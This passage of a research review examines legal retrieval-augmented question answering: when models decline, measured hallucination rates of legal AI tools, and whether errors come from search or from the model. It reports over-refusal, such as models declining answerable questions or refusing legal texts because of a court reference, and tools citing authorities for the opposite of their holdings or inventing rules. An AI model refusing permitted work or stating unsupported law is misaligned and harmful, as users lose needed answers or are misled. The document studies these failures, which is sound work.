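A text can pass a similarity threshold without answering the question. Suppose the search for the scratched floor returned only the invented Article 12, which requires the landlord to refund the deposit within thirty days. It would probably pass because it is about deposits, but it doesn't specify which deductions the landlord may make.

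*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a better test. The retrieved text is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. Article 12 is sufficient for "How long does my landlord have to pay?" but not for the question about the floor. Judging this doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can do it before it replies. Judgments by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

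The definition has an important gap for legal use because a text can be sufficient even if it is wrong. A repealed version of Article 12 would meet the definition as easily as the current one.

Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models less likely to decline general knowledge questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Text in the prompt may make a model more confident even when the text doesn't help.

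But declining whenever the text is insufficient would be too strict. Models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, because they had learned the answer in training, filled in a missing step or guessed correctly. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right, and had the model decline when the combined score was low. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2–10%, depending on the model. The stricter rule might still be better for legal question answering, because users can't check even a correct answer if it has no source.

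### When one of two provisions is missing

Chae and colleagues tested the same problem in Korean fire-safety law. They used GPT-4o to write multiple-choice questions that each required two linked provisions. For example, one provision defines a "windowless floor" as a storey whose openings total no more than a thirtieth of its floor area, and the other defines floor area. They removed 1,076 questions that could be answered from the first provision alone and kept 3,395.

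Each model answered with no legal text, with both provisions, and with only the first provision. In the last case, the only answer counted as correct was that the information was insufficient. The prompt included an instruction to choose that option if the text didn't contain the answer.

| Model | Wrong with no law | Wrong with both provisions | Declined with both provisions | Answered with one withheld |
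|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.5% | 1.3% | 13.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.5% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 45.6% |
| Exaone3.5-7.8B | 25.6% | 10.2% | 8.1% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 14.9% | 5.7% | 48.7% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 30.5% | 10.2% | 5.3% | 57.0% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model, but it declined to answer 13.4% of the questions for which it had all the necessary law. The other models declined fewer of these questions but gave many more wrong answers.

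The last column can include legally correct answers, so it is not a rate of false legal statements. A model that remembered the definition of floor area could choose the legally correct option and still be counted as wrong, because it had ignored the instruction to rely on the text. This probably happened often, since the models chose the correct option 56% to 67% of the time when they were given no legal text.

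A similarity threshold would not have prevented these answers, because the provision the models received is about the right subject and would probably be highly similar to the question. The system needs to detect that the provision refers to a definition elsewhere, then fetch that definition or decline to answer.

Further training on legal text improved both Qwen3 models' answers when they were given either none or all of the relevant law, but made them less likely to decline to answer when a provision was missing. LuWen's language model went through similar training, but Wu and colleagues do not report testing whether it declines.

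### When the right case is missing

Demir's October 2026 experiment tested newer models on American case law. Each of the 5,314 questions showed a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model had to choose the right holding from five, or answer that none was right. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

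Six of the models were ordinary language models, mostly small, inexpensive ones run at low reasoning settings. Four were decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows some of each.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% |
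| pplx-decider | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language | 85.6% | 2.1% |

Jev chose a wrong holding least often, but it also rejected about a quarter of the questions that had a correct holding. Gemini 3.8 Flash balanced these two errors better. Larger models or more reasoning might reduce the errors, but *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites research in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer.

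Demir also tried accepting Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same option. On the 70% of questions held back from tuning, this cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% and barely changed correct answers (78.5% and 78.0%), but needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Xi and colleagues also used several models, but their system always returned the highest-scoring answer, even if all three answers were poor. Declining to answer when the models disagree looks safer.

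The test simplifies what happens after a search. The models chose from a short list and had an explicit option to decline, while a legal assistant has to write its own answer and decide for itself whether the law is missing. The test also covers only one kind of gap, a holding from the wrong case. Another is that the right case might be present but overruled.

### Training models to decline

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) worked on reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models to write better ones. They took 100 questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia, and removed the supporting passage and others on the same topic from half the sets of retrieved texts. For those sets, the reward model had to score a reply that declined to answer above one that answered.

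Franzone and colleagues rewrote the training replies to make their lengths more similar, because a refusal is usually much shorter than an answer and a model can learn to prefer a certain length instead of checking the evidence. With this change and some general training data, an eight-billion-parameter model picked the better reply in 84.9% of pairs, up from 59.3%. The pairs also covered errors other than failing to decline, and the researchers did not test whether the training improves answers in a complete legal question-answering system.

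Rewarding every refusal would also reward some models that already refuse legal text for reasons unrelated to missing law. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tested small models on 1,652 paragraphs of facts from Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments. Llama 3.1 8B refused 40.3% of the paragraphs when the prompt began with a reference to a supreme court, and 19.0% when it did not. Qwen 3 8B refused almost none in either case. A test of a legal system should therefore record the reason for each refusal. Otherwise, a model that avoids descriptions of crime could be mistaken for one that refuses because the relevant law is missing.

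## How often do legal systems with retrieval still give unsupported or wrong answers?

In tests from 2024 to 2026, between 4% and 48% of answers from legal systems with retrieval contained at least one unsupported or wrong statement, depending on the model, the questions and the definition of an error. These rates alone don't show whether retrieval reduced errors, which requires a comparison with answers to the same questions without search. In most such comparisons, the answers with retrieval had fewer errors, but the best-known comparisons also changed the model or its instructions.

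### One answer, four measures

Published error rates differ partly because researchers count different things. Suppose a tenant asks how long a landlord has to refund a deposit, and the search returns the invented Article 12, which gives thirty days from the end of the lease. The system answers that the landlord must refund the deposit, has thirty days to do so, and must count from the end of the lease. It adds that the tenant must ask for the refund in writing. Only that last claim, one of four, lacks support in the article, but a study that scores whole answers could count the entire answer as an error.

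Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, split each answer into claims, the smallest statements that can be checked separately. Article 12 supports the first three of this answer's four claims but doesn't mention a written request, so the fourth is unsupported unless it appears in the reference answer used for comparison. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, judge the whole answer against the law itself.

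| Measure | What it counts | Result for this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-level rate | Share of claims that are unsupported or contradicted | 25% |
| Answer-level rate | Answers with at least one such claim | Counts |
| Strict answer-level rate | Answers with at least one contradicted claim | Does not count |
| Magesh and colleagues' hallucination rate | Answers with a false statement, or with a source that does not support the claim it is cited for | Counts if the law requires no written request, or if the answer cites Article 12 for one |

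An answer can pass one test and fail another. If the system retrieves Article 12 after the legislature has repealed it, an answer that follows the article faithfully passes Das and colleagues' test because the retrieved text supports it, but Magesh and colleagues would count it as a hallucination. If the search missed another article that does require a written request, a correct statement of that rule without a citation would count as a hallucination only for Das and colleagues. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a claim should count as reliable only if an authority justifies it for the relevant place, date and court.

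Length matters too. If each claim has the same independent probability $p$ of being unsupported, an answer with $n$ claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At $p = 3\%$, the answer-level rate is 14% for an answer with five claims and 37% for one with fifteen. A system that writes longer answers can therefore have a higher rate even if its individual claims are just as reliable.

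### Eight systems and 317 questions

In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), Das and colleagues analysed answers to 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's Civil Code. GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's questions and reference answers from the text of the law, and a legal expert checked them. Each system retrieved ten 600-token passages with either BM25 or the embedding model E5 and gave them to one of four language models.

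The table shows the share of answers with at least one faulty claim. "Broad" covers unsupported and contradicted claims, and "strict" covers only contradicted ones.

| System | GDPR, broad | GDPR, strict | Civil Code, broad | Civil Code, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 20.1% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 36.2% | 5.3% | 22.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4 with BM25 | 30.9% | 14.7% | 15.5% | 20.8% |
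| GPT-4 with E5 | 20.1% | 11.4% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B with BM25 | 20.1% | 20.8% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B with E5 | 21.5% | 10.7% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 | 29.5% | 20.8% | 45.8% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with E5 | 48.3% | 24.1% | 32.1% | 27.9% |

Most faulty answers had only one faulty claim. For example, GPT-5 with E5 gave 54 faulty answers about the GDPR, of which 32 had one faulty claim, 13 had two and nine had three to eight. The rate of faulty claims was therefore much lower than the rate of faulty answers. The claim rate ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 with BM25 to 17.9% for Llama with BM25, both on the Civil Code.

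The broad rate differs from the rate of wrong legal advice because it includes unsupported claims that may be true. For example, a model may give a correct detail of the GDPR that is in neither the retrieved passages nor the reference answer. The broad rate also leaves out some wrong advice, such as when a model applies a retrieved rule to the wrong situation.

The strict rate should be closer to a count of false statements, but it is higher than the broad rate in five of the sixteen comparisons in the table. This should be impossible, because every contradicted claim also counts under the broad measure by definition. Perhaps the two measures compare claims with different texts. A claim that agrees with a retrieved passage but contradicts the reference answer might then count only under the strict measure.

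The other problem is that the automatic checker is poor at identifying contradicted claims. Das and colleagues compared its labels with a legal expert's and found that it had caught one of the seven contradicted claims about the GDPR and eight of the 24 about the Civil Code. Of the roughly 38 GDPR claims that it labelled as contradicted, only one was.

### The better search depends on the model

GPT-5 gave fewer faulty answers with BM25 than with E5 on both laws, while GPT-4 gave fewer with E5. The two smaller models did better with BM25 on the GDPR and with E5 on the Civil Code, though for Mixtral the difference on the GDPR was only two answers.

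Answer length explains much of the reversal for GPT-4. On the GDPR, 2.9% of its claims were faulty with BM25 and 3.0% with E5. But its answers averaged 13.5 claims with BM25 and 6.9 with E5, so the BM25 answers were more likely to include at least one faulty claim.

GPT-5 gave fewer faulty GDPR answers with BM25 than with E5, and shorter answers can't be the reason, because it wrote nearly twice as many claims per answer with BM25 (17.9, compared with 9.5). The share of its claims that were faulty was 1.5% with BM25 and 5.6% with E5.

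By the strict measure, however, GPT-5 did better on the GDPR with E5, giving faulty answers 5.3% of the time, compared with 10.7% with BM25. Most of the extra faults with E5 were therefore unsupported claims, some of which were probably true. GPT-5 also gave more correct claims from memory with E5, which suggests that it was filling gaps in what the search had found. For this model and law, a developer who wants a source for every statement would choose BM25, while one who worries only about false statements might choose E5. Choosing E5 is hard to justify, though, because the checker has a poor record with contradictions.

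The wording of the question also mattered for the weaker models. Some of the Civil Code questions were worded like those of ordinary citizens and others like those of legal experts. Llama with BM25 gave faulty answers to 80% of the citizen-style questions and 26% of the expert-style ones. With E5, it gave faulty answers to 23% and 36%. This fits the earlier evidence that keyword search works poorly with everyday language. GPT-5 with BM25 gave faulty answers to only 2.9% of the citizen-style questions, so a stronger model can avoid the problem, at least on these 35 questions, which another model wrote.

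### Questions from a legal expert

Das and colleagues also tested six of the systems, all except the two with Mixtral, on 142 questions written by an outside legal expert, half about each law. The next table shows the broad answer-level rate. Its last two columns combine both laws and cover 58 general research questions and 57 false-premise questions, which assume something untrue about the law.

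| System | GDPR | Civil Code | General research | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with E5 | 4.2% | 8.5% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4 with BM25 | 18.3% | 9.9% | 17% | 16% |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 18.3% | 25.4% | 16% | 32% |
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 22% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with E5 | 25.4% | 33.8% | 24% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 | 42.3% | 40.8% | 33% | 47% |

Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends carry over to the new questions, and Llama is still the worst model. However, GPT-5 with BM25, which was the most reliable system on the benchmark, ranks fourth on the new questions. Its error rate on the Civil Code rose from 8.3% to 33.8%.

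E5 also led to fewer faulty answers than BM25 with every model, including GPT-5, although the gap for GPT-5 on the GDPR is only three answers. One possible reason is that GPT-4 wrote the benchmark questions from the law, so they probably repeat more of the law's wording than a person's questions would, which helps keyword search. BM25's advantage with GPT-5 may therefore not extend to real users.

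GPT-4's lead over GPT-5 also needs careful interpretation. On the strict measure, GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in every comparison on these questions. GPT-4 also wrote shorter answers, and the automatic checker was an earlier version of GPT-4. Neither model is current, so the ranking is little help in deciding which one to use now.

### Questions that assume something false

One benchmark question asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement. A system should reject the premise, but many accepted it and based their answers on it.

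Retrieval may not help much when a question assumes a rule that does not exist. A search for rules on public registries will return the closest passages it can find, and few laws list the duties they do not impose. The model has to detect that none of the passages contains the supposed rule.

On the expert's questions, five of the six systems had a higher error rate on false-premise questions than on general research questions. GPT-5's error rate on false-premise questions was 32% with either search method, compared with 16% and 22% on general research. On the benchmark, GPT-5 with BM25 made no errors on false-premise questions, but there were only 13 of them.

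Magesh and colleagues found the opposite pattern in commercial tools, which were most accurate on questions with a false premise. In one question, the user wants a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels. The difference may come partly from the scoring, because they accepted a refusal as correct on these questions alone, provided the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources. There were only 22 such questions, and some were probably easy to recognise as absurd, whereas an ordinary person's mistake about a notice period would be much harder to spot.

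### Commercial tools and GPT-4 in 2024

All eight of Das and colleagues' systems use retrieval, so their results can't show how much it helped. Magesh and colleagues compared three commercial retrieval tools (LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) with GPT-4, which had no database to search. They released a preprint in May 2024, and the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the study as *Hallucination-Free* (2025).

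The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the test so that they could not pick ones that made the tools look bad. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 were about a particular jurisdiction or recent change in the law, 22 had a false premise and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. People graded every answer. On a sample of 48 answers, another grader agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

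An accurate answer had to be correct and cite sources that supported it. An answer was incomplete if the system refused the question or gave correct information without sources. The last column excludes incomplete answers.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
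| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 45% |

GPT-4's hallucination rate was 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three legal tools had lower rates, but Ask Practical Law AI's was lower mostly because it left answers incomplete. When it and Westlaw's tool did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues suggest the extra length as one reason for its higher hallucination rate.

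*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) wrongly describes these percentages as rates of "fabricated citations". Most of the example errors in Magesh and colleagues' paper involve real legal authorities. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had decided. It also stated that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which is impossible on a question of federal law. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as valid and cited the case that had struck it down.

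The tools sometimes invented law. Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. In an example from outside the scored test, Lexis+ AI cited a real case as a notable opinion by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. Another judge wrote that opinion.

The study's only evidence about the benefit of retrieval is its comparison with GPT-4, but the systems differed in more than retrieval. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases, which it had to do from memory because it had no database, and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. A prompt that allowed it to decline would probably have lowered its error rate. The commercial tools also had their own instructions, filters and checks. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so testing it with the search switched off would have come much closer to isolating the effect of retrieval.

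Some writers overstate the benefit of retrieval by comparing rates from different studies. Clio, which sells the legal tool Vincent, does this in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, comparing hallucination rates of 58% to 88% for general models with 17% to 34% for legal tools with retrieval. The higher range comes from Dahl and colleagues' questions about randomly chosen federal cases, many of them obscure. GPT-4's rate was 43% on the same questions as the commercial tools, so the gap is smaller than Clio's comparison suggests.

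### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a collection of guides, templates and checklists, instead of Westlaw's main research tool. LawSites (2024) reported criticism that this made the comparison with Lexis+ AI unfair. Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at a law firm, gave the main Westlaw tool one of the study's questions, which asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case. The tool correctly answered that she had not dissented, whereas Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise.

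The researchers responded that Thomson Reuters had refused three times to give them access to the main tool. The company then granted access, and the June version of the study added the tool's results. The main tool gave twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but also about twice as many hallucinated ones.

Thomson Reuters replied to the new results by reporting about 90% accuracy in its own tests, which used hundreds of questions typical of its customers' research. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the researchers had included kinds of questions that its customers rarely ask. This may explain part of the gap, but hallucinations were also common on the general research questions. Outsiders can't check the 90% figure without the company's questions and grades.

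LexisNexis objected to the definition of a hallucination and told LawSites that it had upgraded Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, after the test. It also wrote that it promised "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. That promise covers only whether a cited document exists, not whether it supports the answer.

Dahn (2024), the head of Westlaw product management, recommends the word "errors" in the post *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. This is sensible, given how often writers have misread the 17% to 33% range.

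### Law students with and without retrieval

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that measured errors in the work people produced with and without AI tools. According to the 2025 working paper version, the researchers gave 127 law students six tasks, such as writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with vLex's Vincent AI (Law Quadrangle, 2025). The researchers randomised which tool went with which task. Unlike o1-preview, a reasoning model, Vincent AI used retrieval.

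Students' work contained three hallucinations when they used Vincent AI and eleven when they used o1-preview, according to LawSites (2025). If every student finished every task, they produced 254 pieces of work with each tool, or about one hallucination per 85 pieces with Vincent AI and one per 23 with o1-preview. LLRX reports that students working without AI had roughly the same rate as those using Vincent AI.

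These rates are far below those of the commercial tools in Magesh and colleagues' test, but they count only the hallucinations that remained after students had a chance to check and correct the tool's output. Many of the students' tasks were also not legal research questions.

The difference between three and eleven is also weak evidence. If each hallucination were equally likely to come from either tool, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. The tools differed in more than retrieval, since Vincent AI ran on different models and supplied ready-made prompts.

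In the trial, the quality of the work rose by about 10% to 28% on four of the tasks with o1-preview and by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. o1-preview also improved the depth of the analysis on three tasks. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, and fewer hallucinations did not mean better legal work overall.

### Three legal products and ChatGPT

*VLAIR* (2025), a report by the American testing company Vals AI, compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. In July 2025, Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three legal research tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and had no incorrect elements.

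ChatGPT was accurate on 80% of the questions and the legal products on 78% to 81%, according to LLRX, so about one answer in five was inaccurate. The lawyers scored lower, at 69% in LLRX's account and 71% in a press release from Alexi. Accuracy fell by 14 points when the questions required a survey of several jurisdictions.

ChatGPT did as well as the legal products, but it searched the web during the test. The result therefore compares searching the open web with searching legal databases. It doesn't show whether retrieval made a difference, because it doesn't include a model without search. It suggests that a correct answer does not always require a specialised database, though a database may still provide better sources. According to Alexi's release, its product was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law, such as statutes and cases.

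The range of products was also limited, with all the market leaders missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. If vendors withdraw when their results are poor, the published scores will be too favourable.

### Evidence from 2026

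Some newer tests kept the model and questions the same and changed only the search. With GPT-5.5, the LexPath system cut wrong answers about Chinese market regulation by more than a third. For questions about older versions of German statutes, web search helped Claude Opus 4.5 but not ChatGPT-5.2, while a search limited to the law in force on the relevant date helped both. Retrieval can therefore prevent many errors in a strong model, but only if it finds the right version of the law.

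Those systems were research prototypes, and there is less evidence about the products that lawyers buy. *From Process to Evidence*, a July 2026 review, describes the independent research as snapshots that cover a few products and different tasks. Magesh and colleagues tested software from spring 2024, which the vendors have since updated or replaced. The error rates they reported may be much too high for current products, but newer versions can also introduce new errors.

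Court cases show that errors still reach judges, but not how often. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. Demir reports that in October 2026, another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

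A second AI system could check the answers, but current models miss many of the subtler errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether frontier models notice when a cited authority is on the right topic but makes a different point. The models accepted such citations 40% to 63% of the time. Retrieval may produce this kind of error, because a search by words or meaning tends to return texts on the right topic.

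Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 was 55.0%, which implies that about three in five of its warnings were false alarms. A lawyer would still have to read the cited cases to tell which warnings were real. GPT-5 also took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, so checking a long brief could be slow and expensive.

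## When an answer is wrong, did the search fail or the model?

Researchers can separate the two causes by having a model answer the same questions with no documents, with the documents the search found, and with the correct documents supplied by hand. The search failed if the model answers correctly only when given the correct documents, and the model failed if its answer is wrong even with them. How much the search contributes to errors varies widely between tests. On long German exam essays, supplying the correct statutes raised scores by only two to six points out of 100. On Australian questions that each depended on one passage, a better embedding model alone raised scores by 17 to 20 points.

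### Three runs of the same questions

Suppose a developer tests a tenancy assistant on 200 questions. A lawyer has written the answers and picked out the relevant law for each.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No documents | 90 |
| Retrieved documents | 120 |
| Correct documents, supplied by hand | 156 |

The search adds 30 correct answers to those the model gives from memory. A perfect search would add 36 more, which is the most that better routing, ranking or thresholds could gain. Answering the other 44 questions correctly requires a better model or better instructions.

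These totals hide changes in both directions, so the developer should also compare the runs question by question:

| | Right with correct documents | Wrong with correct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Right with retrieved documents | 110 | 10 |
| Wrong with retrieved documents | 46 | 34 |

Of the 80 wrong answers with retrieved documents, the search caused 46 and the model caused 34. Ten answers may have got worse by chance, since a model's answers vary from run to run, or because the search had found something useful that the lawyer overlooked. If an answer was right in the run without documents but wrong after the search, the retrieved text probably misled the model.

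Supplying the correct documents both adds the missing law and removes the irrelevant texts. A fourth run that adds the correct documents to the retrieved ones would separate these effects.

### German exams with the statutes supplied

*GPBam* tested all three conditions on 81 public-law cases from an exam preparation course at the University of Passau. Each case consists of about 900 words of facts and requires a complete legal opinion. The reference solutions average about 7,000 words and 52 cited provisions, most of which do not appear in the facts. Three language models grade each opinion against the reference solution from 0 to 100, and the median grade is used.

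Without documents, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 67.1. The other 30 models all scored below 44. Seven of those 30 then answered the same cases again with eight search set-ups, and once more with the text of the provisions cited in the reference solution. The collection contained 91% of those provisions.

| Model | No documents | Best of eight searches | Correct statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
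| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 32.9 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 30.6 | 33.1 | 35.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 29.8 | 32.4 | 35.6 |
| Magistral-Small | 23.3 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 25.2 |

Giving the models the correct statutes raised every score, but even DeepSeek lost more than half of the marks. Missing statutes therefore explain only a small part of these models' failures. The middle column overstates how well the search performed, because the best of eight results will include some luck. With the basic combination of keyword and embedding search, Mistral-Small-3.2 and Magistral-Small scored about two points lower than with no documents.

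The researchers also checked whether a list of the right provisions might help by giving away the structure of the solution. When they gave three models only the names of the provisions, the gain disappeared. They then gave the same models only the ten provisions that the solution cited most. Gemma and gpt-oss kept nearly all of their gain, and DeepSeek kept about two thirds. For some models, a search that found the central provisions would be almost as useful as one that found all 52.

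No human graded the essays, and three of the seven models also served as judges. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 21 essays, it ranked them much as the panel had but gave lower marks for invented provisions and reversed conclusions. If the panel was too lenient on these errors, its scores may understate the value of having the real text.

### Headnotes and rewritten questions

Statutes rarely name the doctrines that lawyers use to discuss them. *GPBam* found doctrinal terms in 0.39% of statute passages but 38.5% of court decisions. It therefore added 38,966 headnotes, which are short summaries of court decisions, as a second source.

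Using the headnotes to find statutes worked better than putting their text in the prompt, which brought no significant improvement. The system retrieved twenty headnotes and looked up the provisions listed with each one as the basis for the decision. With 50 passages in the prompt, this raised recall from 16.5% to 23.9%. DeepSeek's score rose from 43.2 to 47.9, the same as when it was given the correct statutes, but Gemma's fell from 35.2 to 32.2. The other five scores changed by less than two points.

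Before searching, a language model rewrote the case as three to five short legal concepts or questions. This tripled recall at 50 compared with using the raw text of the case as the query. All the searches for the essays used these rewrites, so their effect on the essays is unknown.

In another set-up, a model predicted which provisions would apply, and the system fetched them by number instead of searching. This found 9.0% of the cited provisions in ten passages, compared with 3.5% for keyword and embedding search together. Ten passages can hold at most about 19% of the provisions a solution cites. For state law, the search was slightly better (4.3% to 3.3%), perhaps because models have learned less of Bavaria's statutes than of federal law.

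### Tracing each claim to its source

Das and colleagues separate search failures from model failures without running the model on the correct documents. They split the reference answer into claims and check whether the retrieved passages support each one. The search missed a claim if no passage supports it, and the model missed it if a passage does but the system's answer omits it. The next table estimates both kinds of failure per 100 claims in the reference answers, using the paper's averages.

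| System | GDPR: search missed | GDPR: model left out | Civil Code: search missed | Civil Code: model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 35 | 13 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-4 with BM25 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-4 with E5 | 35 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Mixtral-8x7B with BM25 | 17 | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Mixtral-8x7B with E5 | 33 | 18 | 19 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 35 |
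| Llama 3.1 8B with E5 | 34 | 19 | 20 | 24 |

On the GDPR, the embedding search E5 lost more claims than any of the models did. With BM25, the search and the GPT models lost similar numbers of claims, but Llama lost more than the search did.

BM25 missed 35% of the Civil Code claims in the runs with Llama and Mixtral but only about 10% in the runs with GPT-4 and GPT-5. These figures should be nearly identical, because the search happens before the model receives anything. The two sets of runs probably used different search settings. If so, poor search partly explains the high error rates of Llama and Mixtral with BM25 on the Civil Code.

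Das and colleagues also trace claims that appear in the system's answer but not in the reference answer. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the GDPR, these made up about half of all claims, and nearly all of them came from relevant passages. Relevant passages were the largest source of such claims for every system, which the researchers take as a sign that models misread or overgeneralise the right text. But a claim counts as coming from a relevant passage only if the passage supports it, so many may be true details that the reference answer left out, such as an exception to the rule.

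### A benchmark that blames the search

For *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) wrote 100 questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each designed so that one passage out of 4,876 would answer it. They tested every combination of three embedding models and two language models.

| Embedding model | Found the right passage | Correct with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Correct with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
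| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 95% | 93% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 77% | 76% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 75% | 73% |

Accuracy changed by up to 20 points with the choice of embedding model and by at most two with the choice of language model. Butler and Butler conclude that performance depends mainly on search. They founded the company that makes Kanon 2 and paid for the benchmark, a conflict of interest they disclose.

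The conclusion depends on which models were compared. The embedding models differed greatly on these questions, which deliberately avoid the wording of the passages, while the two language models were about equally strong. A weak language model might have made as much difference as a weak search. The comparison also included no run without documents and none with the correct passage supplied. With the two weaker embedding models, the language models answered at least a fifth of the questions correctly although the search had missed the intended passage, so they must have used other passages or what they had learned in training.

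Butler and Butler classify errors in a fixed order. Any answer that the retrieved text does not support counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct. A supported but wrong answer is a retrieval error if the right passage is missing and a reasoning error if it is present. When a model invents a rule because the search found nothing useful, the error therefore counts as a hallucination rather than a retrieval error. The researchers recognise that poor retrieval can lead to hallucinations. The retrieved text supported 82% and 87% of GPT-5.2's answers with the weaker embedding models and 97% with Kanon 2.

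### A benchmark that blames both

Li, Ai and colleagues (2025) ran all three conditions on the Chinese legal consultations in *LexRAG*. Their best search found only 27% of the relevant articles in its first five results. A language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, graded the answers from 1 to 10, with the lawyers' answers as the standard for an 8.

| Model | No articles | Five retrieved articles | Correct articles |
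|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 7.24 | 7.09 | 7.37 |
| GLM-4 | 6.98 | 6.76 | 7.17 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 6.71 | 6.61 | 6.88 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6.45 | 6.26 | 6.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.28 | 6.29 | 6.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.87 | 6.75 | 6.30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.30 | 5.38 | 5.97 |

The articles that the search retrieved lowered the grades of four of the seven models, while the correct articles raised the grades of all seven, so a better search could have avoided the harm. But even the correct articles added at most 0.7 points, and Li, Ai and colleagues conclude that the models also need a better understanding of law.

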